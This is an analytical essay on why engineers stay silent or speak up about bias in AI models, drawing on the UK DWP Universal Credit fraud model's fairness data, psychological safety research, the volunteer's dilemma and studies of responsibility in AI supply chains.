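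The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all four premises were true, because the argument treats telling someone about a disparity as claiming that the model is biased. An engineer can ask for a check, which requires much less evidence than asking for the model's withdrawal. Suppose that catching a real bias now is worth 100 on the arbitrary scale used earlier, and that the company loses 4 by running a check and 60 by withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is worthwhile only if the chance of bias is above 60%. A check is worthwhile above 4%, or above 8% if it would catch a real bias only half the time. With numbers like these, an engineer who is far too unsure to ask for withdrawal can still have ample reason to ask for a check.

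DWP's fraud model works on the same principle. A flag only prompts a member of staff to look at the case, and doesn't establish that the claimant is a fraudster. Since the department flags claimants on suspicion, it could hardly require an engineer to be certain before reporting possible bias in the model.

Engineers still have good reason for some patience. Suppose an engineer reports ten small-sample gaps in a year and three turn out to be real. If each check takes two days, colleagues spend 14 days checking false alarms. By the fourth or fifth, the manager will open these messages last, which lowers q, the chance that speaking leads to a fix, for every later finding, however solid. An engineer who looks at enough subgroups will also find some gaps by luck. Withdrawing a model isn't always safer either, because the people who take over the screening may be more biased than the model was.

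These drawbacks are much smaller if the engineer reports only what the numbers support. The engineer could write that the model shortlisted 16 of 120 women over 50, against 20% of men, that this may be chance, and that two recruiters could find out more by re-reading the 104 rejected applications. The recruiters would read them mixed with 104 from rejected men, without names, ages or the model's scores. At five minutes per application, that is about 17 hours of work instead of three months of waiting. If the recruiters would have shortlisted as many of the men as of the women, the engineer has lost little credibility, having never claimed that the model was biased. The engineer could also check the old logs, which may include the missing 137 women if the model was already running in earlier quarters.

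### The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness analysis

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) faced most of these difficulties with a machine-learning model it has used since May 2022 to flag requests for Universal Credit advances. Its internal analysis of February 2024 showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in how often the model flagged people and in what happened to the flagged requests. Computer Weekly reported that DWP blacked out which age groups and nationalities fared worse. Officials said this was to stop people gaming the system.

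DWP nevertheless saw no "immediate concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment", mainly because a human makes every decision. It gave the same reason for having no immediate concern about race, sex, religion and sexual orientation, none of which it had analysed, so the reason can't depend on what it measured. Human review does limit the damage from a wrong flag, provided staff don't simply go along with the computer, but the analysis did not discuss that risk. DWP has since described a safeguard that partly addresses it. Staff receive flagged requests mixed with a control group, and nobody tells them the risk score or that the model picked the case.

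DWP also expected some of the disparities, because older and disabled claimants are already linked to a higher rate of Universal Credit payments. Such an explanation can be legitimate, and it can be tested. If a group carries more of the risk the model is meant to detect, flags on its members should be correct about as often as flags on anyone else.

DWP published such figures in July 2025, for requests made in the year to March 2025. It counted a flag as correct if staff then refused the advance.

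| Group | Compared with | How often flagged (ratio) | How often the flag was correct (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats the result as good if both ratios point the same way, as they do for the youngest claimants, whom the model flagged more often and more accurately. The model flagged claimants aged 45 and over more often but was right less often, and DWP conceded that the model was not working as well as expected. DWP advised caution about the group aged 66 and over, which made up only 0.1% of the data. Caution makes sense for the exact figure of 49.24, but the direction is not in much doubt, since the difference was statistically significant even in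 so small a group.

The measures of bias give conflicting results for nationality. The model treated UK and non-UK nationals alike in that its flags were correct about as often for both groups, but it flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Because the flags were about equally accurate, the share of all requests that the model flagged and staff then approved must also have been at least 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals. The people who made those requests had done nothing to justify a refusal. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, older claimants and non-UK nationals were more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence, a burden that DWP's one-day median delay doesn't capture.

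Critics objected to the judgement and to how little DWP had measured. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project accused it of a "hurt first, fix later" approach. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called the disparities bias and, as Computer Weekly reported, said that nationality, relationship status and reported illness are proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. DWP says its figures cannot stand in for those characteristics. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP agreed to publish its analyses. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs* quotes Neil Couling, the director general responsible, promising that analysts outside the team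 running the model would oversee those analyses. That promise matters for engineers because it takes some of the judgement away from the people with most reason to defend the model.

Whether a disparity is justified also depends on what the model achieves. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* put the number of people the DWP model profiled in one year at around a million. According to a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP says its wider controls indirectly prevented far more fraud, but did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

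By December 2025 Couling had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment". According to the transcript of the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), he reasoned that fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics, for instance by claiming to be disabled, so a model that looks for fraud will seem to target those people. He argued that the real test is whether the model finds fraudsters better than it flags legitimate claimants. This is a fair point about base rates, but his example fits the published figures badly. The model flagged people who reported an illness only 0.37 times as often as others, though a reported illness is not the same as a disability. The model also did worse on his own test for claimants over 45.

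When the MP Sarah Olney asked about older claimants, Couling said that pensioners can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner, so the system flags such couples as odd. Olney pointed out that the problem started at 45, and Couling replied that pensioners' partners can be much younger. His explanation may be right, but the July assessment had no figures for age and couple status combined, which would be needed to test it, and the model flagged couples slightly less often than single claimants. Retraining was still under way 22 months after the internal analysis.

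The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) wrote to the committee about the model's effectiveness assessment in July 2026. In August the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry without further action. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had shown it, partly through classified information, that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. That rules out the crudest form of discrimination, but it doesn't explain the published ratio of 2.27, because a model can pick up group differences from other data. According to Chen and colleagues, the idea that ignoring a characteristic makes a model fair is thoroughly discredited. The IMA's conclusion that EU citizens face no increased risk could still be correct, since the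 ratio covers all non-UK nationals, not just EU citizens.

In October 2026 an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none. It said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That wording presumably leaves out sending advance requests to staff for a decision. DWP is now testing another AI model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP says that staff will make all the decisions. DWP gave the same main reason for seeing no immediate concern in February 2024.

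## Psychological safety and what it predicts

An engineer who reports that the model shortlisted only 16 of 120 women over 50 may look foolish if the gap turns out to be due to chance. How much the engineer worries about this depends partly on the colleagues who will read the message. People therefore often recommend raising a team's psychological safety to reduce silence at work. Researchers have studied psychological safety for decades, but mostly by asking whether people admit mistakes, ask for help and suggest improvements. They have much less evidence on whether it leads anyone to tell a senior manager that a product treats people unfairly.

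### What the term covers

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defined psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Admitting an error, asking for help and questioning a plan are all risks of this kind, because colleagues may think less of the person who does them. Team members mostly take the belief for granted and seldom discuss it.

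In that study's questionnaire, each team member rates seven statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Agreeing with "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" lowers the score, as does agreeing that it is difficult to ask teammates for help. Agreeing that members can bring up problems and tough issues raises it. The team's score is the average across its members.

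Psychological safety is closely related to trust, but it describes a whole team. Trust is the expectation that other people's actions will favour your interests, so an engineer can trust one colleague and nobody else. Edmondson thought that psychological safety included trust and went beyond it, but conceded that her data could not conclusively separate them.

She also distinguished psychological safety from constant good cheer and permissiveness, which people often mean by a "safe" workplace. A team can be pleasant because nobody disagrees, and she cited research in which close-knit groups became less willing to challenge one another. Speaking up doesn't depend on permissiveness either, and high stakes can encourage it. A nurse in her earlier hospital research explained that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager".

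The scale doesn't measure job security. A director two levels up could still fire an engineer who gave the best possible answer to all seven statements.

### More errors in the better-led hospital units

The idea of psychological safety owes a lot to a study published in 1996, in which Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors but found that they had more. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a web summary of the paper, trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential written reports. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Rates tended to be higher in units whose staff thought better of the nurse manager's coaching, with a correlation of 0.74.

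Edmondson's explanation was that good managers made people willing to report errors. Some of the best evidence for it comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Errors they learned of only because staff volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If the well-led units had been more careless, their charts should have shown more errors too.

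With only eight units, however, an observed correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the split fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The survey statement closest to the later idea of psychological safety, about whether people hold mistakes against you, had a correlation of only 0.44 with the error rate, which was also not significant. Better evidence comes from a second researcher, who interviewed staff and ranked the units by openness without having seen the error counts or the survey. The ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit out of place. Even so, Edmondson wrote that actual and detected errors were "confounded inextricably" in her data.

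### Two teams with forty disparities each

A company that counts reports of bias has the same problem. Suppose two teams each maintain models with 40 disparities that someone in charge should decide how to handle. One team is open and logs 80% of them, while the other is guarded and logs 20%.

| | Open team | Guarded team |
|---|---|---|
| Disparities that deserve a decision | 40 | 40 |
| Written in the log | 32 | 8 |
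| Taken to someone who can change the model | 4 | 4 |

A director who compares the logs will conclude that the open team's models are four times as bad. The logs can also make a team's models look worse when they have improved. If the guarded team fixes ten disparities and starts logging half of the remaining 30, its count rises from 8 to 15.

An independent audit could show whether one team's log is longer because its models have more faults or because the team records more of them. Auditors could search each team's models without seeing its log, find ten disparities in each, and then check how many the team had already logged. On these figures, they would expect eight for the open team and two for the guarded one. Dividing each log's total by that share (32 ÷ 0.8 and 8 ÷ 0.2) gives an estimate of 40 disparities for both teams. The estimate is rough because it relies on only ten disparities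 per team. It also assumes that logged disparities are no easier for auditors to find than unlogged ones, which is doubtful because obvious disparities are easy for both engineers and auditors to spot.

The bottom row of the table, which counts the disparities that never reached anyone who could act on them, matters most to the people the models assess. The count was 36 for each team. A researcher who counted log entries as reports would find that openness quadrupled reporting but miss that it made no difference to escalation.

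### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

For the 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer to find out whether safer teams did more "learning behaviour", including seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. Safety correlated with learning behaviour at 0.80 when members rated their own team's behaviour, and at 0.60 when outside managers who received the team's work rated it.

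One would expect this drop if people who are happy with their team rate everything about it highly. The outsiders may have done some of this too. Their ratings of how much a team learned and how well it performed correlated at 0.81, and Edmondson avoided testing one against the other because the outsiders barely seemed to distinguish them.

In interviews, workers on a team that stained furniture parts said that when someone downstream pointed out drips, they thanked the person and fixed the drips. Under an earlier leader, they said, they would have looked for something that person had done wrong. On a publications team that scored low for safety, a member complained that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

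One product development team spent a long time on approaches that led nowhere. Some of its members didn't want to question the assignment because, as a colleague put it, they worried about "getting their hands slapped by management", who were outside the team. This is a closer parallel to a biased model than drips on a chair, which are the team's own fault and which the team can fix that afternoon.

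Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, so her study can't show whether psychological safety leads teams to discuss mistakes or results from it. She expected each to influence the other, since members have reason to feel safe after their team discusses a mistake without punishing anyone.

### What 136 samples add

Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension*, combined 117 studies covering 136 separate samples. These are some of their average correlations with psychological safety, after a correction for imprecise questionnaires:

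| Outcome | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice | 0.31 | no estimate |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Speaking up, which researchers call "voice", has one of the weaker links to psychological safety. If both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that about 60% of employees who feel safer than average also speak up more than average, compared with 40% of those who feel less safe. For learning behaviour, the figures would be about 71% and 29%.

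Even the 0.31 figure may overstate how much psychological safety would help get bias escalated. Frazier and colleagues define voice as suggesting improvements to current practices, which is milder than telling a director that a product should be paused. According to Psych Safety's summary of a 2023 review by Elizabeth Morrison, pointing out problems makes people more anxious, while offering ideas makes them prouder. The outcomes in the meta-analysis do not include reporting wrongdoing or raising an ethical concern.

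Most of the evidence also comes from people describing both their team and themselves. Only 13% of the correlations drew on different sources, such as an employee's rating of safety and a supervisor's rating of behaviour. Effects were 27% larger when the same people answered everything at once than when researchers used different sources at different times. The results for individual task performance call for caution, because the correlation was 0.40 when someone rated the performance but 0.07 when researchers measured it objectively. It was also 0.54 in published studies but 0.19 in unpublished ones.

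Frazier and colleagues still found moderate effects in the better-designed studies, so shared method can't explain everything.

### Speaking and silence are not opposites

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier studies and found that how much people speak up and how much they keep to themselves are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.15.

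An engineer either raises a particular problem or keeps quiet about it, but over a year one engineer can do more of both than another. For example, one engineer might notice 20 problems, raise 12 and keep quiet about eight, while a colleague notices two, raises one and keeps quiet about the other.

Sherf and colleagues argue that people speak to bring something about, so they care whether it will work, but stay silent to protect themselves, so they care whether speaking is dangerous. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of their study, reports results that fit this argument. Expected impact accounted for 67% of the explained variation in speaking and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% and expected impact for 11%.

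Those percentages divide up only the variation that the predictors explain, so the 85% doesn't mean that fear causes 85% of silence. The researchers also questioned people repeatedly over six months and found that perceptions of safety and impact predicted later speaking and silence, but not the reverse. This supports the proposed direction of cause, although something else, such as a change of manager, could still have influenced both the perceptions and the behavior.

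In the decision rule, expected impact is q, the chance that speaking leads to a fix, and safety lowers c, what the engineer stands to lose by speaking. Both affect the same choice, so the rule doesn't explain why safety would matter more to silence than to speaking. Perhaps people who expect results go looking for problems, and so may raise more of them without necessarily withholding fewer. If so, the finding describes how people behave over a year better than it describes what an engineer will do about one disparity already in the log.

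### A full log and few escalations

The open team in the example had 32 log entries and four escalations, a pattern that is hard to explain by fear of colleagues. In software, writing a criticism where teammates can read it takes some courage. *Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces* (Santana, Monte and colleagues, 2025) points out that a pull request, in which a developer asks colleagues to accept a change to shared code, can leave the colleagues' criticism on permanent public record. In an unsafe team, the paper adds, such practices may lead people to censor themselves. A team that fills its log voluntarily probably isn't very afraid of its own members.

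Engineers on a team may expect an escalation to change nothing, or they may fear someone higher up. Psych Safety suggests visible follow-through on suggestions to encourage speaking in the first case, and protection from punishment to reduce silence in the second. More team-building would do little for either group.

A manager could find out more by taking ten entries that nobody escalated and asking the engineer who recorded each one what they thought would have happened if they had escalated it. If most of them say "nothing", the head of product could respond to all ten entries within a fortnight, with reasons for any refusal. But an engineer who is frightened of a director may well say that escalating would have been pointless, because that is safer than admitting fear.

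A gap between logging and escalating can also be innocent. All 40 disparities in the invented example deserve a decision, but a real log also contains noise. A team that escalates four of 32 entries may have picked the right four, though the manager would have to read the other 28 to know.

### Admitting a bug and objecting to a product

Recent research on software teams mostly concerns admitting errors and working well together. In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026) mapped 112 studies published up to June 2026, of which 67 had evidence on productivity and 25 on software quality. Their search also accepted broader terms such as "human factors", so some of the studies may barely cover psychological safety itself. None of the mapping's six research questions concerns ethical objections. Santana and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and report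 benefits for teamwork, software quality and job satisfaction.

*Safety First* (2026) is less relevant here than it may look, because it examined psychological safety alongside whether employees use AI tools in their regular work, not whether they object to an AI product. Its safety questionnaire also includes an item on whether teammates "raise concerns they have about team plans or decisions". Using that questionnaire to predict whether people raise concerns would be partly circular, because it already measures that behavior. The 1999 scale has a milder version of this problem, since one of its seven statements is about bringing up tough issues.

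Findings about reporting bugs may not apply to reporting bias. An engineer who admits a bug risks looking careless, but everyone on the team wants it fixed and the team can usually fix it. Saying that the shortlisting model is unfair to women may mean criticising a colleague's work, and colleagues may disagree that anything needs fixing. The remedy could also force the company to give up a product that customers like. The engineer therefore risks looking disloyal, and a team's relaxed attitude to mistakes does not reduce that risk.

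The survey by Olson and colleagues comes closer to ethical concerns, though it did not measure psychological safety. Of the practitioners who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, 75 felt that their opinions on such issues were valued and 48 didn't say so. Yet at least 24 of those 48 must have shared their views with higher-level colleagues more than rarely, because only 23 respondents said they rarely or never did. Evidently, practitioners don't need to feel valued to speak to superiors about ethics. The survey doesn't show whether those 24 asked for a decision or only mentioned their views.

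### "Make people feel safe and they will escalate"

This advice works only if managers can make a team feel safer, its members then hold less back, what they say reaches someone with authority, and no other obstacle is big enough to keep them quiet.

There is little evidence that managers can deliberately raise psychological safety. Manzoor and colleagues found 44 studies on ways to strengthen it, but concluded that evidence on whether these work, or last, is limited. Teams that have good relations with their leader tend to feel safer. In the meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, the team-level correlation was 0.44 when the same people rated both, but only 0.15 when the ratings came from different sources. The lower figure may understate the link, since people's own view of their leader could affect their sense of safety more than an outsider's view does.

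There is better evidence for the claim that people who feel safe hold less back. The six-month study by Sherf and colleagues supports it, as does the hospital research, where staff in the more open units seem to have volunteered more errors. Neither is an experiment, but it would be surprising if the claim were false.

The advice is weakest where it assumes that safety within a team helps a concern reach people outside it. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson described safety as "very much a local phenomenon", typical of a work group of four to 20 people and not of an organisation's culture. The person who can pause a hiring model may not belong to the engineer's group. Suppose the harm to the engineer from speaking is 20 in the decision rule, with 5 coming from teammates' reactions and 15 from those of managers further up. A perfectly safe team removes the 5, but the remaining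 15 still exceeds the 14 on the left side of the rule, so the engineer stays silent.

A close team may even make escalation harder. One statement on the 1999 scale is that no teammate would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts. An engineer who values the team will know that taking the shortlisting model's flaws to the head of product might make the colleague who built it feel undermined. Frazier and colleagues ask whether psychological safety has a dark side and cite one study, in which Pearsall and Ellis (2011) found that teams inclined to judge actions by their results were more likely to cheat when safety was high. Teammates who can speak freely to one another can also propose keeping a problem quiet. By Edmondson's definition, a team whose loyalty prevents criticism is cohesive rather than safe, but such a team could still score well on the scale's statements about mistakes,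 help and respect while uniting against outsiders.

The psychological safety scale measures whether people believe it is safe to speak up, not what happens to those who take a concern to the top. That belief can be wrong. If a company persuades engineers that speaking up is safe, and a director then blocks the promotion of the first one who escalates, that engineer would have been better off too afraid to do so.

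Safety probably helps more earlier, when a finding is still doubtful. An engineer who isn't embarrassed to show colleagues a half-finished analysis will get it checked sooner. In the example, suppose their checks raise p, the chance that the finding is right, from 0.7 to 0.9. The left side becomes 18, which exceeds the 15 remaining on the right, so the engineer escalates unless earlier escalations that produced no fix have lowered the expected chance of one.

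## Whose job it is to speak

An engineer can be sure of a finding, unafraid of anyone and confident of a fix, and still say nothing because colleagues can see the same chart and each may be leaving it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The more people who could act, the less any one of them feels obliged to. Companies that build AI also divide the work among many teams, so an engineer may believe that bias is another team's job.

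### Waiting for someone else

From outside, this looks like not caring. The decision rule separates the two. An engineer who doesn't care about the rejected women has a low B, the value placed on a fix. An engineer who is waiting for a colleague may have a high B, but expects their own report to add little. Let r be the chance that somebody else will raise the finding anyway. The engineer's report matters only if nobody else does, so the rule becomes

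p × q × B × (1 − r) > c

With p = 0.7, q = 0.4, B = 100 and c = 20, the left side was 28, which is above c, so the engineer spoke. If r is 0.3, the left side drops to 19.6, which is below c, and the engineer keeps quiet even though they are as concerned about the applicants as before.

If the two engineers learned that nobody else had looked at the chart, the one who was waiting would have a reason to write to the head of product, but the indifferent one still wouldn't. A manager who mistakes waiting for indifference may arrange a talk on why fairness matters, when it would be quicker to tell the engineer that nobody is dealing with the problem.

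### The voice bystander effect

*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that employees are less likely to take a problem to a manager if they think their colleagues know about it too. That would explain how managers can remain unaware of something everyone on the front line knows.

Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from the business school where two of the researchers worked, describes three studies. In the first, a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, employees were less willing to speak up about problems they saw as open secrets. A survey alone can't establish the cause, since management may have already ignored the problems that everyone knows about. The other two studies were experiments, with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults, and had similar results.

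In all three studies, the effect held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking and whether they thought it would make a difference, so fear and futility do not fully explain it. Maryland Smith reports the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is unclear whether r in a typical team is closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

The open team in the earlier example, with its 32 log entries and four escalations, may have had this problem. When an engineer records a disparity in a log that the whole team reads, it becomes an open secret. Automated monitoring could do the same, because when software posts an alert in a channel of ten engineers, each knows that the other nine received it too.

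### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985) modeled the situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Suppose that n engineers see a disparity, that a fix is worth B to each of them, and that one report is enough to get it. An engineer who speaks loses c, which is less than B. Each engineer's best choice then depends on what the others do. An engineer who knew that a colleague would speak would stay silent and still get B, while one who knew that nobody else would speak would do it and end up with B − c.

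Now suppose that all of them behave alike, and each stays silent with probability s. Speaking gives B − c for certain. Staying silent gives B unless the other n − 1 engineers are silent too, so on average it is worth B(1 − sⁿ⁻¹). If either option were worth more, everyone would switch to it. In equilibrium the two must therefore be equal:

B − c = B(1 − sⁿ⁻¹), so s = (c/B)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that all n stay silent is sⁿ, or (c/B)^(n/(n−1)). If speaking costs a fifth of what each person gains from the fix, the results are:

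| Engineers who know | Chance that a given engineer speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Adding witnesses makes it less likely that anyone speaks, because each engineer's chance of speaking falls by more than the extra potential speakers can make up for. Diekmann also noted that each engineer's average payoff is only B − c, no more than an engineer would get by always speaking up.

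A cost of one fifth of the benefit is low. With the figures used above, an expected benefit of 28 and a cost of 20, the chance that nobody speaks is 51% with two engineers and 69% with ten, if a second report would add nothing to the first. With the original figures, 14 and 20, there is no dilemma, because an engineer would stay silent even if nobody else knew.

In the model, people decide at the same moment without talking. Engineers on one team can talk, and if two of them agree which one will write to the head of product, they have solved the problem. According to Diekmann, only the version with free communication gives a definite answer about what a rational player should do. Time also helps, because after a quiet week an engineer can guess that nobody has spoken up. But the engineer may instead conclude that the others looked at the chart and saw nothing wrong.

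The model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from a report and takes the same risk by making one. In the hiring case, most of the benefit goes to women outside the group deciding whether to speak, and an engineer on a work visa risks more than one with savings. A manager might also dismiss one message but not three, which gives the second and third engineers a reason to speak that the model leaves out.

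Laboratory results only partly fit the theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, contrary to the theory. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) studied people who played once, in groups of three to about 100. Volunteering did not steadily rise or fall with group size, and a higher cost of volunteering discouraged people only in the smallest groups.

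The experiment closest to a workplace found that team size had no effect on volunteering. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people on a German online job platform and paid them €0.90 each to rate 30 user comments for hate speech. They then asked each worker to volunteer to rate 30 more. If at least one team member volunteered, everyone on the team would get another €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had three members, 30 or 300. At those rates, a team of three would have no volunteer about one time in ten, and a team of 30 would practically always have one.

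About 93% of the workers could recall the size of their team, so they hadn't overlooked their teammates. They also volunteered more when the bonus depended only on their own choice. Having teammates seems to have made people hold back somewhat, but having 299 instead of two made no further difference. Team size did matter in a follow-up where the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no importance beyond the money. Team size may therefore matter less to people when they think the work is worth doing, which is encouraging for anyone who wants engineers to report bias. However, rating another 30 comments doesn't risk annoying a boss, as reporting bias might.

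One result seems to contradict the (1 − r) in the rule. Workers who expected a teammate to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, perhaps because they didn't want to look selfish. But Hussain and colleagues studied whether coworkers know about a problem, which is slightly different from whether they will act on it. An engineer can believe that everyone has seen a disparity without having seen anyone act on it. Shared knowledge may give engineers an excuse to stay silent, while expecting others to act makes them feel they should too. If so, one visible escalation could prompt more.

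Bystanders to street violence help more than the theory would suggest. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* describes an analysis of security-camera footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, in which at least one bystander intervened in just over 90% of public incidents, though much of a crowd could still have been holding back. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect did not hold in dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could even make people more likely to help. But a fight is easy to recognize, whereas ten engineers looking at a ratio of 0.70 may not agree that anything is wrong.

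### Another team's job

All of this assumes that the engineers think the problem is theirs. In the hiring company, the data team can point out that the labels came from managers' old ratings. The modeling team can show that the model's error rates are equal for men and women. The product team lets each customer decide how many applicants to shortlist, nobody has asked the lawyers for an opinion, and the responsible-AI team approved an earlier version. These statements can all be true while the model keeps shortlisting women at 0.70 times the rate for men.

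For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they saw dealing with it as someone else's job, usually outside their own team. Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity is good engineering, but it also leads people to treat anything outside their part as somebody else's concern.

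One participant built machine-translation demonstrations from open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because others had made it. He also did not think it was his job to address biased translations, because the next engineer would know about bias and "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus thought he was stating the facts as he saw them, not making excuses. Unlike him, the bystander in the volunteer's dilemma knows that the job is partly theirs and hopes that someone else will do it. Telling him that nobody had spoken up might therefore not have changed what he did.

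Other participants described the same division inside a company. One said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI. A user-experience researcher left the ethics assessment to engineers because "it was not my role", although he suspected someone who talked to customers might fill it in better. A technical lead at a company building virtual-reality services for defence-industry clients was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users.

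Some people acted on their concerns without escalating them. One engineer looked through a client's videos for an "object tracking" project and realised that the system would monitor garment workers and count their breaks as doing nothing. The workers' day ran from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team gave the project low priority until the client drifted away. This worked because the system had not been built yet, whereas a deployed model keeps running even if its team neglects it.

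Engineers accept bias as their problem more readily than most harms. Widder and Nafus found that narrow forms of bias got attention, partly because failures in face recognition were well publicised and partly because an engineer can measure these forms within one component. One participant, who did military AI research, worried more about mathematical bias in weapons than about whom his customers would aim them at. The study had only 27 participants, all but one of them men, so it shows how such reasoning works but not how common it is.

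Even engineers who test their own component carefully can miss a disparity in the whole system. Suppose one supplier's software discards CVs it can't read, another's filters applicants by skills, and the employer's own model ranks those who remain. At each stage women get through at 0.89 times the men's rate, so each team's component passes the four-fifths test. Over all three stages the ratio is 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.70, which fails it.

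*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists interactions of this kind among the reasons an organisation may not know about risks in the AI it uses. The supplier may also withhold what it knows, probably for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created a risk. A risk that arises from interaction may appear only once the system is in use. The first person to see the disparity could then be an analyst at the employer, who can't retrain the supplier's model. The supplier's engineers could retrain it but might never see the employer's results. The paper proposes that the organisation using the system remain primarily responsible, but that regulators take more account of what each supplier contributed, knew and could control.

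Other research describes the same pattern. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers left the main responsibility to users, no matter how responsible the developers themselves were. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that sharing responsibility among roles, teams and levels within one organisation can leave no single person answerable. That paper and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) both cite Widder and Nafus, so they are better evidence that researchers accept Widder and Nafus's account than that it is true.

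### What an ethics team changes

A specialist ethics or responsible-AI team removes some of these obstacles. Engineers have someone to tell, and the team has the time and training to decide which measure of fairness applies. In the volunteer's dilemma, the team acts as an extra player who always speaks, so everyone else can safely keep quiet.

That only works for disparities the specialists know about. Suppose they review one deployed model in five, but an engineer assumes there is a 90% chance that they would have caught the gap. With r = 0.9, the left side of the rule falls from 28 to 2.8 and the engineer says nothing. If the engineer knew that r was really 0.2, the left side would be 22.4, enough to justify speaking. The company could correct that mistake by publishing a list of the models the team has reviewed, with the date of each review. It could also name one person who must receive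 such findings.

An ethics team can also turn fairness into low-status work for everyone else. Widder and Nafus found that teams often gave ethics paperwork to contractors. One contractor was frustrated that he had to finish work left undone by a team he had joined only temporarily. Contractors are in a weak position to ask a company to pause a profitable model, and even permanent ethics staff can find it risky to ask. At one company, executives cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns, and an engineer on the team learned of the decision from an announcement. He agreed with it but wished he could have been involved. Engineers who see executives settle ethical questions without them may reasonably conclude that someone senior is already watching for problems.

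### The skin-tone camera study

If engineers leave bias alone because they think it isn't their job, training might change their minds. For *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech and Finelli (2022) surveyed 120 engineers in the United States through the online work platform Mechanical Turk. They asked each engineer to imagine working on a phone camera for face recognition and learning that the boss was falsifying data. In one of four randomly assigned versions, the data were about whether the camera worked equally well on light and dark skin. The others concerned toxic materials, disability requirements and sexual harassment reports.

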